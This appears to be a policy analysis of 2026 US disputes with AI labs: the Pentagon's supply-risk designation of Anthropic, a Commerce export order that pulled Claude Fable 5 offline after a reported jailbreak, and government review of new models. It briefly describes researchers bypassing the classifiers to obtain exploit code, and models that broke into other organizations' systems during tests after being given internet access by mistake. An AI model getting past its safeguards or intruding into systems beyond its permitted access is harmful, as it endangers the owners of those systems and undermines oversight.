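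Lin had considered such incidents and thought them minor. In the refusals she describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. These incidents give little reason to expect sabotage but more reason to doubt that Claude would always do what a commander wanted, and the majority thought such doubt was enough under § 4713.

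Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its support for AI regulation. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, in which he complains about the company's statements to the press. On due process, Katsas found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 allows an agency to act first and give notice later when national security is urgently at stake.

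Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she thought the law was aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when the records of Congress point to a different kind of threat. The words "any person" favor the majority, since Congress could have written "an adversary" again. But the words next to "otherwise manipulate" describe sabotage and malicious tampering, and publicly insisting on a contract term is neither.

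### Why both rulings stand

The rulings can coexist because they concern different designations, under laws with different definitions. Lin had no power over the § 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the bans or the § 3252 designation. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but it may not tell those contractors to stop using Claude elsewhere, and other agencies may not carry out Trump's ban.

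The courts disagree about the Constitution. Lin saw retaliation in much the same events that the D.C. Circuit saw as a failed negotiation. The D.C. Circuit's view does not bind Lin, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against her March order to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) discussed the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expected the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most such requests.

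### A supplier's veto and the punishment for refusing

The case for the government is that elected leaders and their officials must decide how to fight, and that a company should not be able to stop them partway through. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier that becomes part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." The best evidence for such a veto is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He says Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

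Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on another danger, the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. That could happen, but signing the Pentagon's clause would not have prevented it, because the same Claude with the same training would have been running on the same systems. Other labs also train their models to refuse some requests. The danger is a good reason to test models thoroughly and keep a second supplier, but a poor reason to single out the one company that would not sign.

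The government's two arguments justify buying from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but they don't justify telling a contractor to drop Claude from work that has nothing to do with the military.

Anthropic's main worry is the ruling's effect on other companies. It told the court that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision adds to contractors' uncertainty. These concerns are justified, because a supplier that turns down a contract term expects to lose the contract, but under the September ruling it can also lose its place in other companies' work for the Pentagon and be given a label that Congress designed with saboteurs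 in mind.

### What the pressure achieved

The threats did not change Anthropic's position. It had dropped most of its restrictions in ordinary bargaining before anyone mentioned a designation, and it kept the last two afterward. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin's March order stopped the broadest measures within a month, and government lawyers later cited Anthropic's growing revenue and rising valuation as evidence that it had suffered little.

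The exclusion also put less pressure on Anthropic because the government still wanted technology that it could not get elsewhere. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

The Pentagon had more success with Anthropic's rivals. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, or to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit on weapons therefore depends on rules the government can change. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater." Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted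 the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly agreed to similar language in April.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. It got the terms it wanted by changing suppliers. This is weaker evidence for Cheng and Katzke's prediction than a successful DPA order would have been, because Anthropic still decides what it sells and on what conditions. The pressure may have worked better as a warning to other labs, but the evidence for that is limited, since OpenAI and Google may have wanted the business anyway.

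A presidential memo issued in June, after the dispute with Anthropic, requires all suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on, as Constantin reports. Unlike the designation of Anthropic, the rule also covers labs that agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

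## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and government review of new models

The Pentagon could switch suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms, but its attempt to cut the company off from other customers failed in court. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control to take Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 18 days. Export controls require government permission before a technology goes abroad or, in some cases, to foreign nationals inside the country. The government had used them since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China, but it had never applied one to an AI model already on sale.

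### From launch to shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners that Anthropic trusted to use it for defense. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the response. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything useful in an attack.

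At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Late that evening, the company disabled both models completely, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and gotten the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency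 (NSA) shared the concern.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. In its tests, weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even the much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Before the launch, the US and British governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its comparison with other models was specific enough for the government to check. Anthropic also says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong."

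If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew Fable 5 over something users could already do with older models. Officials may not have known that on June 12. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a broader bypass would have given the public those abilities. That risk was a fair reason to pause the model and test it, but not to keep the details from the company that had to fix the problem.

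On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

### How a letter can stop a product

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check their products against it. But the bureau can also privately notify a single company that it needs a license for a particular item, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The company is bound as soon as it receives the letter, and the bureau does not have to publish the requirement, invite comments or apply it to competitors. In August 2022 the bureau sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD to stop sales of their best AI chips to China, weeks before it published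 general rules.

The Anthropic order appears to have worked in the same way. In his June 30 letter, quoted by Cyber Security News, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export the models, "including deemed export." A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's home country, so an export rule could apply to foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices.

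Americans lost the service because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and the order took effect immediately. If it had kept Fable 5 running, it would have violated the order each time a foreigner used the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. A lab with such checks could keep serving Americans under a similar order. The government might then be more willing to issue one, because fewer American voters and businesses would notice.

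An export rule was a poor fit for the stated risk. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and the partners using Mythos 5 had little need for a jailbreak. Officials most likely used export controls because they already had that power. Even that power was open to challenge, since the bureau had long told cloud companies that letting foreigners use software on American servers is not generally an export. But a lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 export control law exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the order before any court had ruled on it.

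### What Anthropic agreed to

The department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic had accepted a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company agreed to:

- detect and address security risks in its models;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for future models;
- report malicious activity.

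Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it causes more false alarms for programmers doing routine work.

The commitments also cover future models. When a new model advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards. Its engineers will work alongside the government's testers, and it will set aside computing power for the testers' research. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and send them its reports on malicious use before publication.

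Commerce can still reimpose the order by letter. The order lasted 18 days but left Anthropic with duties that have no end date. It is harder to tell how much of this Anthropic conceded under pressure, because the company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and presents the commitments as an extension of that work. It also wants the same rules to bind its competitors, so that its own promises would put it at less of a disadvantage.

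### The June executive order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release. The director of the NSA uses the benchmark to decide which models are covered.

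Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," whom officials help choose. Because this limited release comes first, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Arnold & Porter, 2026), but the White House pulled it on May 21 after Trump raised concerns about competition with China.

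The order gives the NSA the decisive role and CAISI's parent agency only a consultative one. This fits the shift that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes, from the safety of AI systems toward security against threats such as cyberattacks.

Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the Fable order a stark contradiction of that promise. The Fable order goes against the promise's intent but probably doesn't violate its wording, because section 3(c) limits only what agencies may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves their powers under other laws, including export controls. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce these provisions in court, so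 Anthropic could not have relied on section 3(c) even if it had been broader.

Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system without statutory authority, and predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt. That is probably right about a formal system, but the government got much of the same effect by using an old statute against one company and making a request to another.

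### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned to open the model to everyone, and Sam Altman publicly called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI's announcement says only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

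OpenAI was under no known legal order to wait those 12 days. But it had just watched the government take a competitor's model offline, and it could expect the same if it didn't wait. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that this implicit threat makes the program voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a de facto and involuntary system of preapproval.

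Both interventions predated the voluntary framework, which the agencies had until August to design. The Fable order came from export law, although Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of both models. A lab that stayed out of the framework would therefore still face the threat of an export letter.

### How review works in December 2026

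The White House finalized the framework in August but has kept it secret. It showed a draft to leading companies at a meeting on August 4, and only the companies that may take part know the details, according to Forlini (2026). In October, outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers or whether it prevents a lab from sharing a model with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

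The White House has published more about what the companies must do internally. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. In early December the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on deadlines with the signatories. By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

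The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The director of national intelligence chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

A lab can legally refuse to submit a model for review, but doing so would be a considerable risk. Commerce could send a letter on launch day, and the lab would lose sales while it argued. The government has shown only once that it will do this, and no leading lab is known to have refused a review since. The threat is therefore credible but untested against a company determined to fight. Anthropic fought the Pentagon over two contract terms but did not fight over Fable 5, where its main product was at stake.

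### Three bills in Congress

By December members of Congress had written three serious proposals to put government review into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Levers it would put into law | Who tests the models |
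|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Outside evaluation and a power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | A license for each advanced model before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Binding safety standards, government evaluators inside labs, limits on capability growth, and liability for harm to others | Government evaluators |

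The MONITOR Act is the closest to current practice. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the administration's approach, which shows they think little of the voluntary system remains. It corresponds to the license to develop advanced AI on Cheng and Katzke's list, though Schiff's version applies at release rather than during development.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Evaluators would work inside the labs and test models even before a company used them internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

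Of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the original July 2026 version. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte, the leading Republican sponsor, has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy.

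All three depend on enough competent testers. Commenting on a similar plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a required check before release would be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It also suggested that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This favors the SAFE AI Act's design, provided that Congress pays for it.

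Sponsors of any bill that has not passed by January will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control. A new licensing law would not by itself stop Commerce from sending export letters. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whatever legal power it uses.

### Speed, standards and Chinese competitors

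Critics' main objection is that nobody knows what a lab must do to avoid an order. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would stop across the industry, because every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. The government has not applied that standard to everyone, which leaves it free to choose its targets. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a model when the president's family has invested in its competitor. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the process is also unfair because the big companies have read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

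A federal judge has since found that the same administration retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, so the fear of abuse is reasonable. But there is little sign that the export order was retaliation. The government lifted the order in less than three weeks and also delayed a model from OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

A published standard for scoring jailbreaks would reduce the room for favoritism, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. A company facing an order has an interest in how the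 scale is set, so the government would need to check the scores itself.

The other common objection concerns China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports could hand Chinese companies a victory in developing competing models and selling them abroad. The order gave foreign businesses good reason to worry, since they could lose access to a model overnight for reasons unrelated to them, while nobody can take back an open model they have already downloaded. There is little evidence so far that customers have switched for this reason, though 18 days was a short time to do so. If, as Anthropic says, Kimi K2.7 already had the abilities described in Amazon's report, the order did little to keep them from foreign attackers. Controls make more sense for the hacking abilities found only in Mythos 5, for which foreign users have no Chinese substitute.

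There is still a good case for acting fast, because a jailbreak can spread online within hours, faster than Congress or a court can assess it. The danger has also become more concrete since June. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their own tools into other companies' systems. Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. The incidents involved testing errors, not customers bypassing safeguards, but they show that the models can break into real systems when a barrier fails.

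Even the order's critics accept some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. An emergency order could expire after two weeks unless officials gave the company their evidence and a court could review it. Such an order would have stopped Fable 5 just as quickly on June 12.
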